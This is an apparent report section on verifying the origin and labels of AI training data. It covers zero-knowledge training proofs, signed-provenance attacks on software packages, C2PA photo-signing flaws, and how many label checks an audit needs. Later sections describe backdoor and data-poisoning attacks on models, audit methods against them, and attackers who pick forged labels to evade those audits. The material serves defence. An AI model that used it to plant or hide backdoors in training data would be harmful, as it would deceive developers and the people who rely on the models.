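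All these systems require trusting a person or a piece of hardware to report what happened. A *zero-knowledge proof* reduces the need for that trust, because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The trainer first publishes a *commitment* to the dataset, a value such as a Merkle root that fixes the contents without disclosing them. In the system built by Akgül and colleagues, the trainer then proves that a fine-tuned model came from running a declared training method on data that match the commitment. Each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one at a time would take 47 to 87 hours.

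| Source | What is checked | Measured cost | Who or what must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ghodsi | Items match what each provider signed | 5–13% of data-processing time, 5–6.5% more storage | Data providers, the user's checking software, the issuers of identities |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Each step's inputs, outputs and software match its record | Under 8% more training time | Processor makers, log operators, the people who verify records |
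| Tan and colleagues | Claims are signed and belong to this exact file | Not measured | Whoever signs the claims, the operator of the gate |
| Akgül and colleagues | The model came from the committed data by the declared method | 17–31 seconds per step to prove, under 0.2 seconds to verify | The proof system, whoever chose the data |

The overhead looks manageable, but the measurements come from small models and from fine-tuning, and large-scale pretraining could be much harder. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reports that nobody had yet built a pipeline in which every stage can be verified. One gap it identifies is the stage that turns raw data into a training set, which is the stage the admission pipeline handles.

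### Malicious software with valid provenance

Software developers already use signed provenance widely, and attackers have found ways to obtain it. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a group of widely used programming libraries. Each package carried a valid signed record that correctly named TanStack's code repository and build process as its source. The attackers had run their own code inside that build process, where it took the temporary credential used for signing.

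SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard for such records, corrected news reports that the packages had met its Level 3. The build platform met only Level 2, which establishes where a package was built but does not isolate one build from another. Level 3 requires that isolation and would have blocked this attack. SLSA points out that even a Level 3 record would not show that the source code was harmless.

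Three weeks later, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's account and added malicious code to several of the company's repositories. The build process turned this code into at least 32 packages with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, a security research team. Isolating the builds would probably not have helped, because the code was malicious before the build began.

SLSA recommends having independent groups build the same software from the same source and compare the results. Dataset developers could similarly have two teams run the same filters on the same stored crawl. The teams' Merkle roots should match, and a difference would expose tampering in either team's process. The comparison would not detect hostile pages already in the crawl, because they would end up in both copies.

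### Signed histories for photographs

The largest test of signed provenance for media is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Participation is voluntary, and Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of digital content. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a *manifest*, a signed list of statements about how the file was made, along with a hash that ties the list to the file. If the file is edited, it no longer matches the hash. The editing program can sign a new manifest, but then whoever checks the file has to trust that program too.

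A developer could use manifests as source labels, for instance to admit only photographs from cameras or to keep out AI-generated images. How safe this would be depends on how well C2PA resists forgery. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analyzed C2PA using formal methods, which search a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They concluded that C2PA does not achieve its own two security goals of detecting tampering with the manifest and with the protected parts of the file.

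An independent server can sign a timestamp for the manifest's signature, but the camera's signed data does not refer to that timestamp. Someone can therefore replace it with another, and the official checking tools display the new date without a warning.

The standard also lets some bytes be excluded from the hash so that people can remove private details such as a location. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) used excluded bytes to produce an image of winning lottery numbers with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. Voting by date assumes that attackers can't backdate items, and a C2PA timestamp alone does not satisfy that assumption.

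Genuine files can also fail a signature check. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. A developer who collects old photographs should therefore check their signatures on arrival and record the results, because genuine signatures may look invalid by the time of training.

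### The Nikon case

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, a service it intended mainly for media organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that when the camera combined several exposures into one picture, it would sign the result even if part of it came from a camera without a signing certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the signed picture passed the official online check. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

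The camera's software used the real key to sign something that its sensor had never captured. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service and announced in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This should have made the pug image fail, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed. Cameras that had not connected to Nikon's service since the suspension could also keep signing images.

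In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that Adobe's tool still accepted the signature on an AI image from the camera, although they date the revocation to November 2025. Another certified tool marked the signature invalid, and neither tool showed the revocation. The standard makes checking for revocation optional, partly because asking a certificate's issuer whether it has been revoked can reveal who is looking at which file. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of revoked certificates would be more private, but the standard forbids such lists.

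A developer can check signatures more easily than a member of the public can, because the developer can run the same software on every file, require a revocation check, and recheck the archive after an incident like Nikon's. These checks would have excluded the pug image from any training set assembled after the revocation, but not from one assembled in the weeks before it.

### True signatures on misleading histories

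A signer can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with AI and added a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the pixels, to identify them as synthetic. They then signed each image with a manifest that described it as edited and did not mention AI. The signature was valid and the watermark was detectable, so each image passed both checks even though its manifest contradicted its watermark. The manifest complied with C2PA, which does not require signers to declare that an image came from AI.

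The team used certificates they had issued to themselves, which a developer would reject if they accepted only approved signers. A real attacker would need an approved program that signs such a manifest. When the team checked the manifest and the watermark together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped copies. But that result depends on the watermark still being there, and other researchers have shown that AI tools can remove many kinds of watermark.

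### What C2PA's defenders reply

Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, published *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) three months before the formal analysis came out, and the report anticipates several of the criticisms. Young and colleagues agree that valid provenance doesn't prove content is true, that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, and that an ordinary camera working offline can't provide high confidence. They want cameras to keep keys in secure hardware.

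Since version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, a signing certificate can show how secure the device or program is. Young and colleagues propose separating strong evidence from weak, with checking tools showing the public only high-confidence results. Ideally, these results would come from a manifest signed in a secure environment and linked to the image by a watermark. The watermark would let people recover a manifest that someone has removed. Young and colleagues also recommend updating the list of trusted signers after every incident.

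This would have helped with the Nikon camera if its certificate had carried a low security level. But images can be forged even at a high level. Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that C2PA tools identify as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest level the programme defines. The app's protection depends on nobody taking full control of the phone, and Buchanan argues that hardware flaws in existing phones make this impossible to guarantee.

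Golaszewski and colleagues add that the certification programme does not examine products technically, so a certified product may not follow the standard. They report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the rest. They regard C2PA as promising but not ready for uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Both sides think signed provenance is worth improving and disagree mainly about how far anyone should rely on it in the meantime.

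Signing closer to the sensor would remove some weaknesses. C2PA cameras sign in their main processor, so an attacker could in principle replace the picture before it gets there. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a prototype from ETH Zurich that signs inside the sensor chip. In September 2026 Apple announced a similar feature for the iPhone 18 Pro, outside C2PA. Sam Gregory, a human rights technologist who has argued for such cameras for over a decade, welcomed the feature in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) but noted unanswered questions. Critics quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that someone can still photograph a screen. The signature would correctly show that the sensor captured those pixels, even if the picture on the screen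 was fake.

### Data without a signature

Anyone can avoid these checks by deleting the manifest. C2PA does not protect against complete removal, and an image whose manifest was deleted looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

Signatures are much better for admitting trusted material than for excluding unwanted material, because a forger can delete an image's manifest. Deletion defeats a rule that rejects only images whose manifests mark them as AI-generated, but it does not help the forger if the developer admits only images with a valid camera signature.

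Rejecting all unsigned data would discard most of the web. According to Young and colleagues, C2PA manifests work for text only in formats that can hold them, such as PDF and Office files, so ordinary web pages have none. Many images don't have one either. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels. Manifests also get lost when websites process files. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define the *durability* of a record as the probability that it survives the changes a file typically goes through. If half of honest photographs started with a manifest and durability was 20%, only 10% of all honest photographs would arrive with one.

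Let h be the share of honest items that arrive signed, and suppose forgers remove the signature from everything they submit. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of forgery by 1/(1 − h).

| Honest items that arrive signed | Honest items lost by rejecting unsigned ones | Increase in the odds of forgery when a signature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 1.02 times |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 times |
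| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |
| 99% | 1% | 100 times |

When few honest items are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery, and rejecting unsigned items discards most of the honest ones. If 1 in 1,000 items is forged and 2% of honest items are signed, about 1 in 980 unsigned items is forged. If 90% of honest items are signed, about 1 in 100 unsigned items is forged.

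The share of items that are signed can differ by source. If a hospital signs every X-ray it publishes, a developer can reject any unsigned X-ray in its name without losing genuine ones. A forger then has to use the name of a source that doesn't sign, so the developer still needs a policy for those sources. Tan and colleagues would quarantine items that lack sufficient evidence. That works for a few hundred models or datasets that people can review, but if 98% of a web crawl is unsigned, nearly all of it would be quarantined.

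## What can a label audit find, and what can it miss?

A signature protects labels only from changes made after signing, so someone still has to look for labels that were already false when signed. People can check labels at random, which works no matter where the false ones are but takes many checks when they are rare. An algorithm can check every label with little effort, but it relies on an assumption about how false labels differ from true ones.

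### How many labels to check

Suppose a share s of the labels is forged, and reviewers who never make mistakes check n labels chosen at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − s of landing on an honest label, so all n miss the forgeries with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one forgery, this must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s), or roughly 3/s.

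| Forged labels | Share | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 of 50,000 | 3% | 99 |
| 300 of 50,000 | 0.6% | 498 |
| 48 of 9,600 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 250 of 100 million | 0.00025% | about 1.2 million |

The first three rows match attacks by Jha and colleagues and by Dahme, and the fourth uses the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. At one minute per check, a full-time reviewer would need about ten years to complete the fourth audit.

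Choosing items more cleverly can't reduce the work by much unless the auditor knows something about where the false labels are. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that to rule out m or more unwanted items in a pool of N, an audit has to inspect at least (1 − β − δ)N/m items on average when the pool contains none. Here δ is the accepted risk of passing a bad pool and β is the accepted risk of failing a clean one. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose each item. With both risks at 5%, ruling out 250 or more forgeries among 100 million items takes at least 360,000 checks on average.

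To find hazardous documents that a hazard filter let through, the auditor also has to sample the documents it admitted. A developer might review only the rejected documents, because these are few and already sorted. That review shows how many harmless documents the filter rejected, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that its result would be the same whether every admitted document was harmless or every one was hazardous. If the developer uses the results from the admitted sample to improve the filter, the new filter needs a fresh sample, because the developer has tuned it to the old one.

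### Forgeries among honest mistakes

Real datasets contain accidental errors too. If 3% of the labels are wrong by accident and 0.5% are forged, checking 598 labels will turn up about 18 accidental errors and 3 forgeries. The reviewers can't tell from any one of these 21 wrong labels whether it was forged.

The total number of errors doesn't reveal the forgery either. The number of honest mistakes in such a sample varies by about four by chance, so a dataset with 3% honest errors and no forgeries could easily produce 21. A developer would need about 7,600 checks to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is 3.5% instead of 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The developer would also have to know beforehand that the honest error rate was exactly 3%, and nobody knows the rate that precisely.

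A random audit puts an upper limit on the overall error rate. After finding 21 wrong labels in 598 checks, a developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all labels are wrong. The limit holds for forged labels as well as honest errors, as long as the labels are final before anyone draws the sample. But 5% of 50,000 labels is 2,500, and Jha and colleagues planted a backdoor with 300. Even if all 598 checked labels were correct, the limit would still be about 250 wrong labels.

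These calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct labels, they add six false alarms, twice the number of forgeries. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which describes a more efficient way to audit, lists expert mistakes among its limitations.

### Sampling by class or by source

A random sample contains few items from rare groups. Trucks make up 2.7% of Dahme's vehicle recordings, so 598 random checks would include only about 16 of them. A developer who cares about every class can draw a separate sample from each one, but this takes more checks in total. To get the same 0.5% limit for ten groups at once with 95% confidence, the developer needs 1,058 checks in each group.

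Error rates can differ enough between classes to justify this. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report a review of all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Seven student volunteers spent about two years on the review and found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, counting pages that fitted no class or more than one. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. An earlier sample of 1,000 documents per class had put the overall rate about a percentage point lower, a bigger gap than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole class notice problems that a sample doesn't reveal.

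Whether sampling by class exposes a forgery depends on which class receives the mislabelled recordings. Dahme's training data had about 182 trucks. If a forger labelled 48 cars as trucks, they would make up a fifth of the "truck" class, and 13 checks there would probably find one. Dahme instead labelled 48 trucks as cars. These are under 1% of the recordings labelled "car", so finding one still takes several hundred checks. Checking the "truck" class finds nothing, because everything left in it really is a truck.

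Sampling by source works better when one annotator or supplier is dishonest. If all 48 forgeries came from a supplier of 500 recordings, 30 checks of that supplier's work would probably reveal at least one. A developer who doesn't know which supplier to suspect has to check 30 recordings from each. For 19 suppliers of that size, that comes to 570 checks, about as many as before. The advantage is that the wrong labels are then concentrated in one supplier's sample, and an honest supplier with a 3% error rate would seldom have more than three in 30.

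Auditors can also use the method in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* to predict which corrections would most change a result that depends on the labels, such as a payment based on wildlife sightings, and check those labels first. The method's guarantee still holds if the auditor decides when to stop based on what the audit has found so far, which isn't true of an ordinary fixed-size sample. However, the auditor has to specify the result in advance, and there may be no result to specify for a backdoor, because it changes what a model does with a trigger that the developer has never seen.

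### Four kinds of algorithmic audit

*Confident learning* compares each label with the prediction of a model that never saw it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the others and use it to estimate the probability that each item belongs to each class.
2. For each class, average the probabilities that the items with that label received for it. This average is the class's threshold.
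3. If an item's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, and no class that passes its threshold has a higher one, count the label as wrong.

For example, if items labelled "truck" get an average truck probability of 0.8, a picture labelled "deer" with a truck probability of 0.85 is suspect. Using each class's own average as its threshold keeps the method from favouring classes about which the model is overconfident.

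Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. A forger who chooses particular trucks to mislabel violates this assumption. The method also needs a model that has learned the right classes from the suspect labels, and systematic errors can prevent that. Larson and Leach found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the 40,000 test documents from the tobacco lawsuits. Confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of eleven models it used, and flagged less than a quarter of the bad labels. The most accurate model found the fewest errors. Many of the mistakes followed the same pattern. Of the documents labeled as letters that the reviewers moved to another class, 84% were memos. A model trained on these labels learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels.

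A *nearest-neighbour* audit doesn't require training a model on the suspect labels. It uses *features*, lists of numbers that an existing model computes from each item so that similar items get similar lists. For each item, the audit finds the 10 or 20 items with the most similar features and measures the share with a different label. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) sets out the audit's two assumptions: neighbours usually belong to the same true class, and the chance of a labelling error is the same throughout a neighbourhood. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the features. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes the approach as sensitive to both the model that computes the features and the distance measure used to compare them.

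A forger can break the second assumption. Take the rare group of ten items from the earlier example, in which someone has flipped six labels, and suppose that each item's nine nearest neighbours are the other nine in the group. An item with a correct label has six neighbours with a different label, so the audit flags it. An item with a forged label has only four, so it passes. The audit would remove the four correct labels and keep the six false ones.

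An audit by *class averages* computes the average features of all items with each label, then checks whether each item is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. It assumes that each class forms a single cluster and that false labels are too few to move the average far. In the attack by Jha and colleagues, about a fifth of the pictures labelled "deer" had false labels. Dey and Islam therefore use a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recomputes the average from the rest.

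The *label-swap* audit, from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), works on a finished model that has already memorised its wrong labels. It uses the gradient, the change in each parameter that would make the model fit an item better. For a memorised item the gradient is tiny, so its size no longer shows that the label is wrong. But the pattern of changes across the parameters still reflects both the picture and the label. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither class. The audit relabels each item as the class whose average pattern is closest and flags it if the new label fits better than the old one. It assumes that the class averages are still meaningful despite the wrong labels in them, and it needs enough items in each class, about 50 in a test with 100 classes.

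### How well the label-swap audit works

The *AUROC*, a common score for ranking methods, is the probability that an audit ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% wrong human labels, the label-swap audit scored between 0.95 and 0.97 after the models had memorised at least 99% of the errors. Ranking labels by the models' loss, the usual way to spot a bad label, scored about 0.75.

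The share of labels it flags is often too low to use as an estimate of the noise rate. If ρ is the true share of wrong labels, the audit flags

ρ × recall / precision.

Its precision was high on these photographs, but its recall was often modest, so its estimates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 43% to 96% of the true rate. Confident learning's estimates were closer to the true rate on average, but its flags were less precise and it required training four more models.

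The two methods differed most when Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each of 100 classes to a single similar class. Confident learning scored 0.69, while the label swap method scored 0.94. That test resembles a forgery more than the others do, but the researchers chose which items to mislabel at random. They tested human mistakes, labels from web searches and artificial noise, but not forged labels.

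The label swap was worse at finding errors between classes that people also struggle to tell apart. In one test it found 54% of wrong labels when the classes were unrelated, but only 28% when they were similar, such as two kinds of tree. On text its average score was 0.72, and once the models had memorised the errors, it usually put the share of wrong labels at 1% to 12% when the true share was around 40%. So far, it would be of little use to a developer of a language model.

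### The same test on different features

Dey and Islam tested whether an audit's success on forged labels depends more on its test or on the features. They used 1,500 false labels from the attack of Jha and colleagues, which makes a network classify dogs with the trigger as cats. They kept the labels and the nearest-neighbour test fixed and changed only the features.

| Where the features came from | AUROC |
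|---|---|
| A network trained on the forged labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The same network trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

On the first set of features, the audit did little better than guessing. Training had pulled the forged pictures towards the class on their labels, so a dog labelled "cat" ended up among cats. The third row is a control, since a developer who had the correct labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that the damage came from learning the forged labels, not from a general weakness in the features this kind of network produces.

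This need not conflict with the label-swap results, even though those came from models that had learned their wrong labels, because gradients and features are different signals. When Li and colleagues compared features in their own memorised models, the neighbour test also did badly. Li and colleagues had also pretrained their models on other images, whereas Dey and Islam trained theirs from scratch. Running the label swap on the forged labels would show whether it works on them.

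Features learned without the labels don't help every defence. Some methods look within a class for a small group of unusual items, which may be the poison. One scored 0.903 on features from the poisoned network but 0.122 on features from DINOv2, which is far worse than guessing. It relies on structure that the poisoned network forms while learning the backdoor, and DINOv2 never learned the backdoor.

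### Deleting the suspects and training again

To test whether an audit leads to a safer model, Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious items, trained new networks and measured the attack success rate. They compared the trimmed class-average audit on DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues had recommended. SPECTRE looks for unusual items within each class, using features from a network trained on the forged labels. The results are averages over three training runs.

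| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Class averages | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog as cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Class averages | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, as its supporters had reported, but to catch 90% of the forged labels it deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the class-average audit. The audit also needs no extra training run on the suspect labels. SPECTRE does much better when it is given the attacker's target class. It then roughly matched the audit on the dog attack, but a real developer wouldn't know the target class.

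After the audit, about a quarter of triggered images still fooled the network in the dog attack and in attacks on two other pairs of similar classes, partly because the network sometimes confuses these classes even without a trigger.

A better detection score did not always lead to a safer model. On the dog attack, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But after the same number of images were deleted by each method, the attack success rate was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with class averages. AUROC measures the whole ranking of 50,000 images, while the developer deletes only the few thousand at the top, where confident learning had found far fewer of the forgeries. Dey and Islam also give examples in which one variant of an audit ranks images better than another but protects the model slightly less well. Those gaps are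 only a few points, close to the variation between training runs, so the evidence against relying on AUROC comes mainly from the confident learning result.

The class-average audit was also the easiest to evade. Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knows the audit and can compute its scores in advance. When the attacker chose forgeries to pass the class-average audit, that audit found 1.4% of the false labels in the dog attack, while the neighbour audit found 58.5%. Having to hide made the attack much weaker. Its success fell to between 14% and 24%, depending on which audit the attacker was avoiding and which the developer used. Deleting suspects accounted for only four or five percentage points of that fall. Beyond some point, catching more forgeries also made little difference. One audit caught 45% of the false labels and another caught 28%, but attack success afterwards differed by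 only about two percentage points.

Dey and Islam acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, as they tested one dataset, one type of network, one working trigger and one number of forged labels. DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of object in CIFAR-10 very well, but it may have seldom seen medical scans or satellite images, and they don't know whether the audit would work on those. Their informed attacker chooses which labels to flip but not what to change them to, so an attacker who chose both could do more damage. They only tried deleting suspect examples, and think that correcting the labels or giving the examples less weight may work better. They also didn't tune the 20% trimming.

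### When a false label looks right

A model places some pictures of dogs close to pictures of cats, so a forged "cat" label on one of them matches the labels of its neighbours. For each pair of classes, Dey and Islam counted how many pictures of the first class could carry the second class's label and still have at least half of their nearest neighbours share it.

| Attack | Pictures that could pass | Attack success, no audit | Attack success after the audit |
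|---|---|---|---|
| Truck as deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car as truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat as dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog as cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit completely removed the backdoor in only one of the four pairs, the one where no picture could pass. This fits the idea that plausible false labels limit an audit, but it is only one case. Among the other three pairs, the number of pictures that could pass made no difference to the outcome. A developer also can't use this number to screen a suspect dataset, because computing it requires the correct labels.

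Better features would reduce the problem but not remove it, because an audit by content can only find labels that look unlikely given the content, and a true label can look unlikely too. Deleting every surprising label would discard the unusual dogs along with the forgeries, and a model may need those dogs to learn what the class includes. People also have trouble judging labels from content. When Larson and Leach had several reviewers label the same documents, the agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A forger who falsifies labels only where honest reviewers disagree can explain each one as an honest judgment.

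The content doesn't always show whether a label is true. If a second reviewer prefers the other answer in a comparison, the first person's preference label may still be true.

Poisoned data does not have to look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that it survived all eleven data-level defences they tested. They suggest combining provenance with audits of both the dataset and the trained model.

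### Why content can't confirm origin

All four algorithms compare an item with its class label. A source label is a claim about the item's history, and two items with different histories can be identical. If someone copies the university's influenza article word for word and posts it under another institution's name, any check that uses only the text must give the same result for the original and the copy, so it can't be used to determine which source label is true.

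Content can sometimes prove a source label wrong, as when a photograph dated 2010 shows a phone released in 2020. But a forger can avoid such contradictions, so their absence is only weak evidence that the label is right. A program that recognises a university's usual style would also accept a good imitation, and it might reject genuine work by a guest author.

The label "human-written" is a partial exception, because text from a language model may have detectable patterns. These patterns are only statistical evidence, and they disappear if a worker rewrites a chatbot's answer in their own words. To find out who produced an item, a developer needs a record separate from the item, such as a signature, a crawler's log or the keystrokes from the annotation task.
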